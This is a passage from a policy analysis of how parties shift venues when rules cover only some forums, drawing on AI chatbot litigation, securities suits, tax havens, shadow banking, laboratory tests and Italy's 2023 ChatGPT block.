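State cases can also reveal evidence that private settlements keep hidden. The same day, a group of attorneys general filed a notice about Character.AI in a Delaware bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the notice draws on the company's records of its US accounts, which Kentucky had cited in an earlier suit. Kentucky's complaint is still an accusation the company can contest, but other states, parents and reporters can now read it.

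Private parties can settle in public too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI developer for copying their books, some of them from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that this didn't excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Because this was a class action, the deal needed the judge's approval. Alsup withheld approval at first and asked for more detail about which books were covered and how authors would claim their money. He gave preliminary approval later in September 2025.

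Authors could read the settlement's terms, object to them, or leave the class and sue on their own. But the settlement prevented a trial and an appeal over the pirated library. It was also possible only because the authors sued over copying and not as users of Anthropic's chatbot, so no terms of use blocked their suit.

| How the dispute ends | Is the complaint public? | Is there a public ruling? | Do others with the same claim find out? |
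|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement before anyone sues | No | No | Rarely |
| Settlement during a lawsuit, as in *Garcia* | Usually | Only on points already decided | If the press covers it |
| Individual arbitration | Not unless someone sued first | Rarely | Rarely |
| Class settlement, as in *Bartz* | Yes | Yes, on whether the deal is fair | Yes, the court requires notice |
| Trial | Yes | Yes | If the press covers it |

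### Did AI rules cause any of these moves?

The chatbot disputes ended up in less public venues, but probably not because of an AI-specific rule. The families in Florida and Texas relied mainly on ordinary law, such as product liability and negligence, rather than an AI-specific duty. According to Character.AI's motion, its terms have included an arbitration clause since the app's public launch, so the company didn't add one in response to these suits. Technology companies also settle similar cases that don't involve chatbots.

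Such a rule could affect future settlements if it applied to only some ways of ending a dispute. Medicine has an example in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a US government database that has let hospitals and licensing boards check doctors' records since 1990. Anyone who pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf has to report the payment, however small. But under what critics call the corporate shield, nobody has to report the doctor if the patient claims only against the hospital and the hospital pays in its own name.

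Suppose a surgeon's mistake leads to a $400,000 payment. If the surgeon's insurer pays, the next hospital that considers hiring the surgeon will see the payment. If the first hospital pays a claim that names only the hospital, the next hospital won't see it. The rules require a report when a patient drops the surgeon from a claim as a condition of settling, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether that was why the patient did so. This is reclassification, because the dispute ends in a private settlement either way and only the name on the payment changes.

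Researchers can't tell from the data bank how often this happens, because the missing payments aren't in it. They would have to compare it with hospitals' or insurers' files on closed claims, which identify the doctor involved. A register of AI harm could have the same gap. If it listed only payments by AI vendors, and a hospital paid for an error by its diagnostic software, the error would not appear on the vendor's record.

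### Why public rulings are a poor sample

Settled cases differ from tried ones, so the rulings that courts publish are not a fair sample of AI harm. A simple model shows why. A case goes to trial when the two sides disagree about the likely result by more than a trial would cost them:

(family's estimate of winning − company's estimate) × damages > both sides' trial costs.

Suppose a family would receive $1 million if it won at trial, and a trial would cost each side $100,000 (these figures are invented). If both sides think the family has an 80 percent chance of winning, the family expects to end up with $700,000 and the company expects to lose $900,000. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial would. If the company instead puts the family's chance at 50 percent, it will pay no more than $600,000, which is less than the family expects from a trial, so they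 go to trial.

A company that would pay an extra $200,000 to keep its internal documents out of court will offer up to $800,000, and the family will settle after all. Cases with clear evidence and embarrassing documents are therefore among the most likely to be settled out of public view.

Private settlements can make public win rates very misleading. Suppose 100 families bring claims. The 60 with strong evidence settle, and the other 40 go to judgment, where 12 win. The published record shows a 30 percent win rate, although 72 of the 100 families received money. Public win rates can also overstate the strength of claims overall, because companies sometimes settle weak ones to avoid legal fees. Neither count includes families who never realised that an AI system had harmed them.

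A similar split can happen within one case. In January 2026 a young woman was about to take four social media companies to trial over claims that they had designed their platforms to be addictive. Snap settled confidentially a week before jury selection, and TikTok agreed to settle hours before selection began. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reports that her claims against Meta and YouTube were to go ahead. A verdict would not cover the two companies that had settled, even though she made similar claims against all four.

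### Why a family might still settle

A lawsuit can be hard on the person it is meant to help. A.F. testified that Character.AI made her son sit for a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. A trial could also have exposed his most private conversations to strangers. Settling spares a child this, and it can bring money for treatment years before an appeal would end.

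A.F. nevertheless told senators that families should be able to seek accountability in court, "subject to public scrutiny". Protecting a child's privacy doesn't require hiding how the product works. Her complaint identified the children only by initials while describing the app's alleged defects in detail, and a settlement could do the same.

Delay also carries a financial risk. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). At auction, one buyer bid just over $32 million for the app and related assets, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). *Chapter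 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. A family that was still suing would probably have to share the proceeds with other creditors or try to recover money from Google and the founders.

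## How securities lawsuits moved between federal and state courts

Securities litigation is the closest precedent for a duty that applies in one forum and not in another. In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, after companies complained that lawyers were bringing class actions for their settlement value regardless of merit. The Act required fraud complaints in federal court to state facts that supported a "strong inference" of intent to deceive. It also suspended discovery until the judge ruled on the company's motion to dismiss, so investors had to find those facts without the company's documents. State courts generally had neither rule, and investors could bring similar claims there under state law.

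### The first counts

Michael Perino and Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School counted the companies that investors sued in securities fraud class actions in 1996, the first year under the Act. They counted companies instead of complaints because several law firms often sue over the same events. Informix, a software company, faced at least 22 complaints in one court. In *Fraud and Federalism* (1998), Perino extended the count to June 1997 and searched a trade newsletter for earlier state suits.

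The newsletter listed only six state class actions for fraud in publicly traded securities from 1992 to 1994. In the 18 months after the Act, investors sued 77 publicly traded companies in state court. Including other companies, they sued 94, and 54 of those faced a suit only in state court. Most of the rest also faced a parallel federal suit, so the state case did not replace a federal one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the leakage rate in 1996. Investors sued 110 companies in federal court, 66 fewer than the average for 1991 to 1995. They sued 40 only in state court, up 34 from about six a year in state court before the Act. Leakage was therefore about 52 percent (34 ÷ 66), or 97 percent if the 30 companies with parallel suits also count as moves.

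Even the lower figure is uncertain. Lawyers had rushed to sue before the Act took effect, which reduced filings in early 1996. The newsletter may also have missed older state suits. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which used a broader definition, counted an average of 16 state suits a year before the Act. That baseline would lower the leakage estimate to 36 percent, although Price Waterhouse also found a large increase in state suits.

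The shift to state court may already have been shrinking by 1997. In the first half of that year, investors sued 83 companies in federal court, close to the old annual rate, and only 14 solely in state court. Perino suggests that lawyers may have found the federal standard easier to meet than they had feared, or been discouraged when state judges dismissed several early suits. They may also have held back so that Congress would see less need to act. A law review article, *The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998*, concluded that claims about the size of the shift were "overblown" but that parallel suits were a serious problem for companies.

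### Why the Act was probably the cause

State courts had long offered investors other advantages, such as longer time limits and the chance of punitive damages, yet lawyers had rarely filed these suits there. The kinds of cases filed in state court after 1995 are also consistent with an attempt to avoid the Act. A case has a better chance under the federal standard if the company's share price fell sharply when bad news emerged, because a large fall makes fraud look more likely. The average fall in federal cases rose from 19 percent before the Act to 29 percent after it. In 20 cases that investors filed only in state court, it was still 19 percent.

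A rival explanation is the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Matsushita v. Epstein*, which allowed a settlement in state court to end related federal claims. A company facing lawyers in both courts could therefore settle with whichever lawyers asked for less. Perino doubted that this explained much, because the same lawyers often filed both suits, sometimes on the same day, and had no reason to undercut themselves. A second suit in state court made more sense as a way to get documents early. In a case against the software company Symantec, lawyers sued in federal court only after obtaining substantial discovery in state court.

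### The repair and its gap

Congress responded with the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. As Justia's *Cyan, Inc. v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018) explains, the Act bars class actions that seek damages under state law for more than 50 people over dishonest practices in securities trading. The bar applies in both state and federal courts, so investors with such claims no longer gained by switching courts.

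Another route to state court stayed open under the Securities Act of 1933, a federal law that lets investors sue over misleading statements in a public offering of shares. The law had always let them choose either court system, and it stopped companies from moving a suit from state to federal court. The 1998 Act didn't make clear whether these rules still applied to class actions. *State Section 11 Litigation in the Post-Cyan Environment (Despite Sciabacucchi)* (Klausner, Hegland and colleagues, 2020) describes how the answer came to depend on location. California's state courts heard these cases for years, while companies sued in New York succeeded in moving the cases to federal court.

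The Supreme Court settled the question in March 2018 in *Cyan v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund*, holding unanimously that the 1998 Act "did nothing to strip state courts of their longstanding jurisdiction" (quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SCOTUS upholds state court jurisdiction over 33 Act claims*, 2018). Mann recalls in *Justices affirm continued authority of state courts over securities class actions* that the justices were frustrated at oral argument by the "gibberish" Congress had written. Congress had probably meant the Act to send these class actions to federal court, but twenty years after it passed, investors everywhere could file them in state court.

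### What happened to filings

The longest consistent data series on state-court class actions under the 1933 Act comes from Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026).

| Period | State filings per year | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 4 | Courts disagree about the 1998 Act |
| 2015–2016 | 22 | The same, with most suits in California |
| 2017 | 13 | Supreme Court agrees to hear *Cyan* |
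| 2018 | 35 | *Cyan* decided in March |
| 2019 | 52 | State courts open nationwide |
| 2020 | 23 | Delaware upholds federal-court clauses in March |
| 2021–2022 | 12 | Clauses available |
| 2023–2025 | 5 | Clauses available |
| First half of 2026 | 3 (in six months) | Clauses available |

The effect of *Cyan* is clearest in New York, where the decision changed the law most. New York's state courts received none of these suits from 2010 to 2017, then 13 in 2018 and 19 in 2019. California, where investors could already sue in state court, had fewer suits in 2019 (15) than in 2016 (19). Its filings had dropped to 7 in between, and Grundfest, Aganin and Schertler (2018) point out in *After Cyan* that the drop coincided with the Supreme Court's decision in June 2017 to hear the case. But filings nationwide were already well down in the first half of that year, so uncertainty about the ruling can't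 fully explain the drop.

State suits rose after *Cyan*, but federal suits did not fall. Federal courts received 26 disputes under the 1933 Act in 2017 and 41 in 2019, including those with parallel suits in state court. Most of the rise in state suits therefore seems to come from new suits and duplicates rather than suits moving out of federal court, unless federal filings would have grown even faster without *Cyan*. Klausner and colleagues report that the share of cases in federal court alone fell from 65 percent in the four years before the decision to 29 percent after it, but that share could have fallen just because the total grew. They found that the number of public offerings did not explain the growth, and they suspect that lenient state rules attracted weak cases.

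Published counts of state cases differ. Klausner and colleagues found 75 between *Cyan* and the end of 2019, while Cornerstone Research counted 87 for 2018 and 2019. Klausner's team counts suits in several states over the same allegations as one case and excludes cryptocurrency offerings. Cornerstone also adds older suits when it finds them. Its *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* listed no parallel suits for 2025, but the midyear report lists one.

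### Did weaker cases go to state court?

Klausner and colleagues compared cases filed only in state court with cases filed only in federal court. State judges granted 28 percent of motions to dismiss, and federal judges granted 39 percent. The sample had 62 rulings, so the difference could be due to chance. About two thirds of cases settled in each system.

The stronger evidence comes from settlements reached after a judge refused to dismiss the case. By then the lenient state rules no longer give investors extra leverage, so settlement size should better reflect the strength of the claim. In these settlements, investors recovered a median of 11 percent of their estimated losses in state court and 20 percent in federal court. This is consistent with lawyers taking weaker cases to state court, but the comparison includes only 16 state settlements, mostly from California, and 20 federal ones.

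Grundfest and colleagues found that for cases filed from 2011 to 2015, the median settlement in California was more than twice the federal median. The companies sued in California tended to be larger, so a weak claim there could still produce a big payment. Plaintiffs' lawyers also argue that federal rules block good claims as well as weak ones, because the rules suspend discovery and the proof is often in the company's files.

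Parallel suits in federal and state court put more pressure on companies. Of 28 pairs of suits that had ended by 2019, 23 produced a settlement in at least one court. A federal judge dismissed a claim against the solar company Sunrun, but a state judge then refused to dismiss the same claim, and the company settled.

Some of the people who produced this evidence had also taken a side. Grundfest signed a brief supporting Cyan, the company that investors had sued, and *After Cyan* discloses that Cornerstone Research and the other two authors supplied data and research for the brief. Their filing counts are still usable because anyone can check them against court records, but "weak" and "abusive" are judgements, and companies and investors have opposite interests in them.

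### Companies write their own fix

Some companies had already begun to close the gap themselves. Covington's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Federal Forum Provisions* (2020) describes how Blue Apron, Stitch Fix and Roku required 1933 Act claims to go to federal court through clauses in their charters, the founding documents that bind shareholders. A Delaware judge struck the clauses down in December 2018, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2020 in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi*.

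Pillsbury's *Salzberg v Sciabacucchi* notes that even after the ruling, a court could refuse to enforce a clause in a particular case, and judges in other states did not have to follow Delaware. Klausner and colleagues therefore urged Congress to give federal courts sole authority over these suits.

State filings nevertheless fell from 29 in the second half of 2019 to 6 in the second half of 2020. The pandemic reached the United States at almost the same time as the ruling, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the ruling caused the drop. Later years provide stronger evidence. In 2022 investors brought 64 disputes under the 1933 Act, nearly as many as the 69 in 2019, but 51 were in federal court alone, up from 16. In the first half of 2026, 9 of 11 were in federal court alone. State courts can still hear these cases, so the clauses probably contributed more to the change than Congress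 did.

### What carries over to AI

Changing courts was easy because a law firm could file much the same complaint elsewhere and its client did not have to move. A firm that learned to avoid the federal rules could also do it again for the next client. Law firms responded within months, while Congress took almost three years to pass a fix that still left a gap. Software vendors and large law firms are in a similar position with AI rules, because they can reuse a workaround for many customers. An employer that hires a few people a year has less reason to look for one.

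The contractual fix may not work as well for AI. It worked for securities lawsuits because the company that wrote the charter wanted disputes to stay in the stricter court. The party that writes an AI contract would often gain from less scrutiny, as with Character.AI's arbitration clause. The charter provision and the arbitration clause are also similar legal tools. According to LexBlog, the Delaware court drew support from *Rodriguez de Quijas*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision that enforced an agreement to arbitrate claims under the 1933 Act. A hospital or government agency with enough bargaining power could still require a vendor to meet the same AI standards in every venue, but a job applicant could not.

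Investors left federal court to escape hurdles to holding companies to account, whereas the worry about AI is that the people who use a system will move to avoid questions about it. State courts were just as public as federal courts and often made companies hand over documents sooner, so moving there did not reduce accountability. The securities record is good evidence that parties respond quickly to a rule that covers only one forum, but weak evidence that they will go somewhere hidden.

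Counts of securities suits filed in state courts before the 1995 Act ranged from two to 16 a year, even though there were court records to search. A move to an internal AI tool would leave no such records.

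## How banking, tax, medical testing and emissions responded to partial rules

Some moves can be measured despite secrecy. Banks in tax havens keep their customers' names secret, but many report the total they hold for residents of each country to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Economists could use these totals to track where money went after governments forced some havens to share information.

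### Bank deposits after the 2009 tax treaties

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but each treaty covered only the two places that signed it. Once France's treaty with Switzerland took effect, for example, French officials could ask about a French resident's account in Zurich but not one in Singapore. In taped conversations, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

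Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested whether other depositors behaved in the same way. They obtained quarterly deposit figures for 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositors' country. They compared pairs of places that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that didn't. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent relative to the pairs without one. Some of the money belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as the researchers assume, they withdrew about 22 percent of their money.

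Most of that money seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60 percent. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. The havens that gained deposits this way were accountability havens, because they attracted money from people who wanted less scrutiny.

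The estimates imply leakage of roughly 80 percent in a simple example. Suppose French residents hold €100 million in havens, including €10 million in one that signs a treaty with France. When the model weights treaties by the deposits they cover, that haven loses about 14 percent, or €1.4 million. The other havens gain an average of 1.2 percent, or about €1.1 million in total, which is roughly 80 percent of the loss. This calculation assumes that large and small havens respond alike, and the 1.2 percent estimate is imprecise.

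The pairs without a treaty are an imperfect comparison group because some of the money moved to them, as in the earlier example of New York employers that hire in New Jersey. Johannesen and Zucman therefore estimated the gains in those havens separately. As a check, they also looked at deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them. However, when they controlled for all year-to-year changes in each haven and each depositor country, they still found a fall under the treaties but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks.

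Most evaders apparently left their money where it was. They had little reason to worry, because officials could request information only about a specific person they already had good reason to suspect. The United States made just 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. There is also little sign that people who kept their money in place became more honest. The share of Swiss interest that residents declared rose no faster in countries with a Swiss treaty than in countries without one.

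Depositors also responded to new treaties but not to changes in a haven's own laws that had the same legal effect. Johannesen and Zucman expected this because a new treaty is more noticeable. A little-known AI rule might likewise cause less venue shifting than a well-known one that imposes the same duties.

People who hid their money most carefully may have moved the most. A French resident who owns a Swiss account through a sham company in Panama is recorded in the data as Panamanian. A treaty covering a tenth of Swiss deposits reduced the Swiss deposits registered to other havens by about 4.5 percent. If French residents secretly owned a tenth of those deposits, they would have had to withdraw 45 percent of their share to cause that drop. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true owners, but it fits the worry that the riskiest users of AI will be the first to leave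 when a rule takes effect.

The havens also moved closer to the required 12 treaties by signing some with each other. These made up almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 and didn't help any country that was losing tax. Many governments have since adopted automatic exchange of information, which doesn't require prior suspicion.

Moving money offshore is the older case that most resembles switching to an offshore AI provider, as Nussbaum's comparison of AI with offshore finance suggests. The main difference is that a dollar is worth the same in Hong Kong as in Zurich, but an offshore AI system may be worse than the one it replaces. Measuring a similar shift in AI would require data that nobody is known to collect, such as how much computing each host sells to customers in each country.

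### Home loans from lenders that aren't banks

Home buyers can end up with a less regulated lender without hiding anything, just by choosing the company with the easiest application. Shadow banks, which make loans but don't take deposits, nearly doubled their share of new US mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Regulators tightened the rules for ordinary banks over the same period, but online lending also improved, so the growth alone doesn't show that the rules caused it.

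Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the two causes. They studied four burdens that fell mainly on banks:

- higher capital requirements
- stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over mortgages
- the closure of one federal supervisor, which moved its banks to another

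The burdens were national, but they affected some places more than others because different banks operated there. The researchers could therefore compare counties whose banks had to raise a lot of capital with counties whose banks already had enough. In all four tests, banks cut lending more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

The lawsuit test shows how much such an estimate can depend on what researchers account for. In slides presenting their research on 3,117 counties, Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks' market share rose by 6.5 percentage points more in a county whose banks had average exposure to the lawsuits than in one whose banks had none. When they also accounted for big banks' share of lending, the estimate fell to about 2.3 points. Much of the first figure may therefore reflect something else about places where big banks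 dominated.

To isolate the effect of technology, the researchers compared online shadow banks with other shadow banks. Neither group faced the rules for ordinary banks, so a difference between them was more likely to come from technology. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Customers evidently valued the convenience enough to pay more for it.

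The researchers then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much shadow banks would have grown without the new rules or the new technology. They attributed about 60 percent of the growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology. An earlier version put the shares at up to 55 percent and 35 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The split depends on the model's assumptions, and other causes may have mattered. Falling interest rates, for instance, reduce the advantage banks get from cheap deposits.

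*Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes similar shifts in other loan markets. It cites a study by Tang of an accounting change that made banks tighten their personal lending. Applications to LendingClub, an online service that matches borrowers with investors, rose by 25 percent in the counties where the change affected banks most. That was only 0.07 extra applications per thousand people, or seven in a county of 100,000. When an unregulated channel is small, a minor shift into it can produce a large percentage increase, which could easily happen with AI.

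### Loans to companies already in debt

In 2013 three US agencies issued guidance to discourage banks from making the riskiest leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). The guidance didn't cover nonbank lenders. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified what they expected. A general fall in demand is therefore a less likely explanation, since it should have affected other banks too. Some of the lending moved to nonbanks.

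Kim and colleagues found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the move didn't clearly lead to more reckless loans. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new business. If a bank turns down a $100 million loan and then lends $60 million to a fund that makes the loan, the bank still bears part of the risk. Similarly, an organisation could give up a regulated AI tool, then hire a contractor who uses one and still depend on the output.

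The amount of lending that moved because of the guidance is harder to estimate. Seru reports that four prominent nonbank firms had more than 10 percent of the market in 2017. That share can't be attributed to the guidance alone, because nonbanks also attracted borrowers by offering a wider choice of loans. Annual lending had also grown by over 40 percent since 2013, so nonbanks could expand without taking existing business from banks.

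Two of the three agencies withdrew the guidance in December 2025. In a joint statement published by the OCC (2025), the supervisor of national banks, they argued that the guidance had caused a significant drop in banks' market share and pushed lending outside the reach of regulators. They also said it was too restrictive and too broad, and acknowledged that the agencies had never submitted it to Congress as the law required.

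Evidence of leakage can therefore support repealing a rule as well as extending it. But the shift of risky lending from banks to other lenders was a failure only if the guidance was meant to stop such lending altogether. If it was meant to protect banks, the stronger objection is that banks then financed the lenders that replaced them.

The withdrawal may also offer a way to test whether the guidance drove lending from banks to nonbanks. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve had not yet withdrawn its version for the banks it regulates. If banks regulated by the OCC and FDIC regained business from nonbanks faster than banks regulated by the Federal Reserve, that would strengthen the case that the guidance had driven lending away. The comparison would be weak if few banks still took the Federal Reserve's version seriously,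 since its legal force was already in doubt.

### Medical tests that laboratories make for themselves

A medical laboratory can buy a test kit from a manufacturer or develop a test of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated kits as medical devices since 1976, but for most of that time it has not enforced the same requirements for laboratory-developed tests. A test qualifies as laboratory-developed only if a single laboratory designs, makes and uses it.

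Medical testing is the closest older parallel to internal AI tools because the lighter treatment depends on who makes and uses the test rather than on its effect on the patient. A wrong cancer result is just as dangerous from a laboratory's own method as from a kit, and software that wrongly rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether the employer bought it or built it. The person affected rarely knows which kind of test or software was used, and when it was made in-house, the regulator has no vendor to ask.

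Laboratory-developed tests first received lighter treatment when they were small in scale. Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* describes the typical early test as one that specialists at a single hospital performed by hand. Laboratories later used automation and genetic sequencing to offer complex tests across the country. Some also sold tests as laboratory-developed even though no single laboratory had designed, made and used them. Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* warns that tests reclassified in this way still need FDA clearance or approval.

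In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to treat tests developed by laboratories as medical devices, with requirements phased in over four years and exceptions for many existing tests. It estimated that the rule would initially affect 79,114 tests at 1,181 laboratories, an average of 67 each. These figures measure the size of the less regulated channel, but not how many tests were there because of the lighter review. A laboratory may develop a test because no kit exists, and manufacturers have sometimes turned laboratory methods into approved kits, moving them into stricter review.

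The lighter treatment applied across the country for decades, so it is hard to find a comparison group that would settle the question. A researcher could look at diseases for which an approved kit became available and see whether laboratories kept using their own tests. But laboratories that did so might have preferred their own tests because they were cheaper or more accurate. The evidence for venue shifting is therefore much weaker in medical testing than in tax or banking, even though medical testing resembles AI more closely.

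Trade groups and laboratories challenged the FDA's rule, and Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck it down on 31 March 2025. He held that laboratory testing is a professional service, not a physical product, and so isn't a device. A radiologist who reads an X-ray depends on a machine, he reasoned, but reading the image doesn't make the radiologist a device manufacturer. The FDA had argued that a laboratory's chemicals and instruments together form a test system, which is a device no matter who assembles it. The agency didn't appeal, and it formally removed the rule that September.

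The FDA's long tolerance of the gap became an argument against closing it. The judge wrote that if these tests had always been devices, the whole laboratory sector had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's restraint. The ruling interprets one medical statute and doesn't decide how any AI law applies. But a company that uses its own AI to serve customers could make a similar argument about a law that covers only "products". The argument would be weaker under the EU's AI Act because of the "own use" wording.

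FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that dropping the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year but gives up $3.7 billion a year in benefits. The ranges around these central estimates overlap, running from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion for the savings and from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion for the lost benefits. The estimates leave out any effect on the development of new tests.

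Laboratories that make their own tests still face some oversight, because a separate federal law requires certification, regular inspections and proficiency testing several times a year. According to the FDA, these checks cover how well a laboratory performs a test, while device review also covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. Most employers that build their own hiring software have no outside inspectors of either kind, so a comparable gap in an AI law could leave people with less protection than patients have.

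### Factories and power stations

Emissions rules show that companies with a strong incentive to move production don't always move much of it. The EU has charged power stations and heavy industry for carbon emissions since 2005, and many people expected steel and cement production to move to countries without a charge. Little relocation was visible in the scheme's early years. Steelworks are expensive to replace, and cement is expensive to transport relative to its price.

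The EU also gave many factories free permits, and the price of carbon was often low. The early record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if factories had to pay the full cost, or of whether companies would build their next plant elsewhere. The free permits limited the damage to industry but also reduced what companies could save by moving, so it is hard to tell how much the high cost of relocating mattered.

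Electricity is easier to replace than steel, because another power station on the same grid can increase its output without anyone building or moving a plant. This helps to explain the high leakage in Fowlie's simulation of California. AI models are similarly easy to replace when a customer can switch to another supplier's model by changing a few lines of code.

### When the benefits spread instead

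A partial measure can also improve conditions outside its boundary. When police concentrate on one street, offenders may move to nearby streets, which criminologists call displacement. But nearby streets can also become safer if offenders don't know exactly where the extra policing ends, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Evaluations of crime prevention have found both effects.

Diffusion distorts a comparison in the opposite direction from displacement. Suppose an audit rule in New York cuts the number of biased hiring tools there by 30 percent. If employers in New Jersey copy the audits and cut theirs by 10 percent, a study that treats New Jersey as unaffected will find a reduction of only 20 percent.

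The Swiss tax data may show partial rules affecting people outside their scope. From 2006 to 2011, depositors declared a growing share of their interest, whether or not their home country had a treaty. Those from countries without one may have expected one soon, or something unrelated may have made all depositors more cautious. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct. AI rules could have a similar effect if companies outside their scope expect legislators to include them later.

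### Which features went with large shifts

| Activity | What had to change | How close was the substitute? | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities lawsuits | The court where lawyers filed | Very close | Rough leakage of 52 percent in the first year |
| Deposits in tax havens | The bank holding the money | Almost identical | An 11 percent fall under a treaty, with most of the money apparently going to other havens |
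| US home loans | The lender | Close, and sometimes more convenient | About 60 percent of shadow banks' growth, according to a model |
| Leveraged loans | The lender | Close | Migration to nonbanks, but no clear figure for the share due to the rule |
| Medical tests | Who developed the test | Depends on the disease | A large unregulated channel, but no estimate of movement |
| Steel and cement | The location of a factory | Close product, high moving or transport costs | Little visible in the early years |

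The clearest shifts occurred where people could move without rebuilding anything and still get nearly the same service. Specialists who handled many cases also made moving easier. A wealth manager who knows how to open an account in Singapore can do it for the next client, and a securities lawyer can reuse a complaint. These features tend to occur together, so six cases can't show which matters most. The tax case also suggests a limit, since even people with money that was very easy to move often stayed when they thought the authorities were unlikely to catch them.

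By this comparison, switching to an offshore AI provider should be relatively easy for a customer who uses a standard model over the internet, and much harder for one whose software depends on a particular supplier. Building an internal tool takes staff and data, so it probably appeals more to large organisations that can spread the cost over many decisions.

Arbitration is a weaker comparison because both sides must agree to it. A depositor could move money out of Switzerland without the French tax office's consent, and investors could choose a state court without the company's consent.

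## What users and agencies did after bans and access limits on digital tools

People can reach most AI systems from a phone or laptop, so the closest precedents are restrictions on other tools they reach the same way. Most of these restrictions block a tool outright, which puts more pressure on users than an audit or disclosure duty would. Users can stop using the tool, switch to another service, or get back into the same one with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Only switching is a change of venue, but use through a VPN also escapes the rule.

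### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using a sample of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days.

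That figure covers only software releases (finished versions that others can download) and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of these programmers published a release on a given day, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity didn't clearly change.

A larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has since replaced this one. It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison group, and uses data from the four working days before and after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear effect on overall output. Programmers with newer accounts became slightly more productive, while experienced ones resolved fewer bug reports and similar tasks.

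Both versions found signs that Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points relative to other EU countries, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. The increase faded over the next three days, which may have been because people had found a VPN or because they had given up. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use to show which. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 percent higher over the week. The researchers also note that many companies ban VPNs on work devices, so a programmer might have been able to get around the block only at home.

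*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for much longer than the other study did, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the block and then recovered. It fell by 15.2 percent among the least experienced quarter of programmers, whereas the other study found that less experienced programmers had gained. The two studies measured output differently and used different comparison countries, so the effect on programmers' work remains uncertain.

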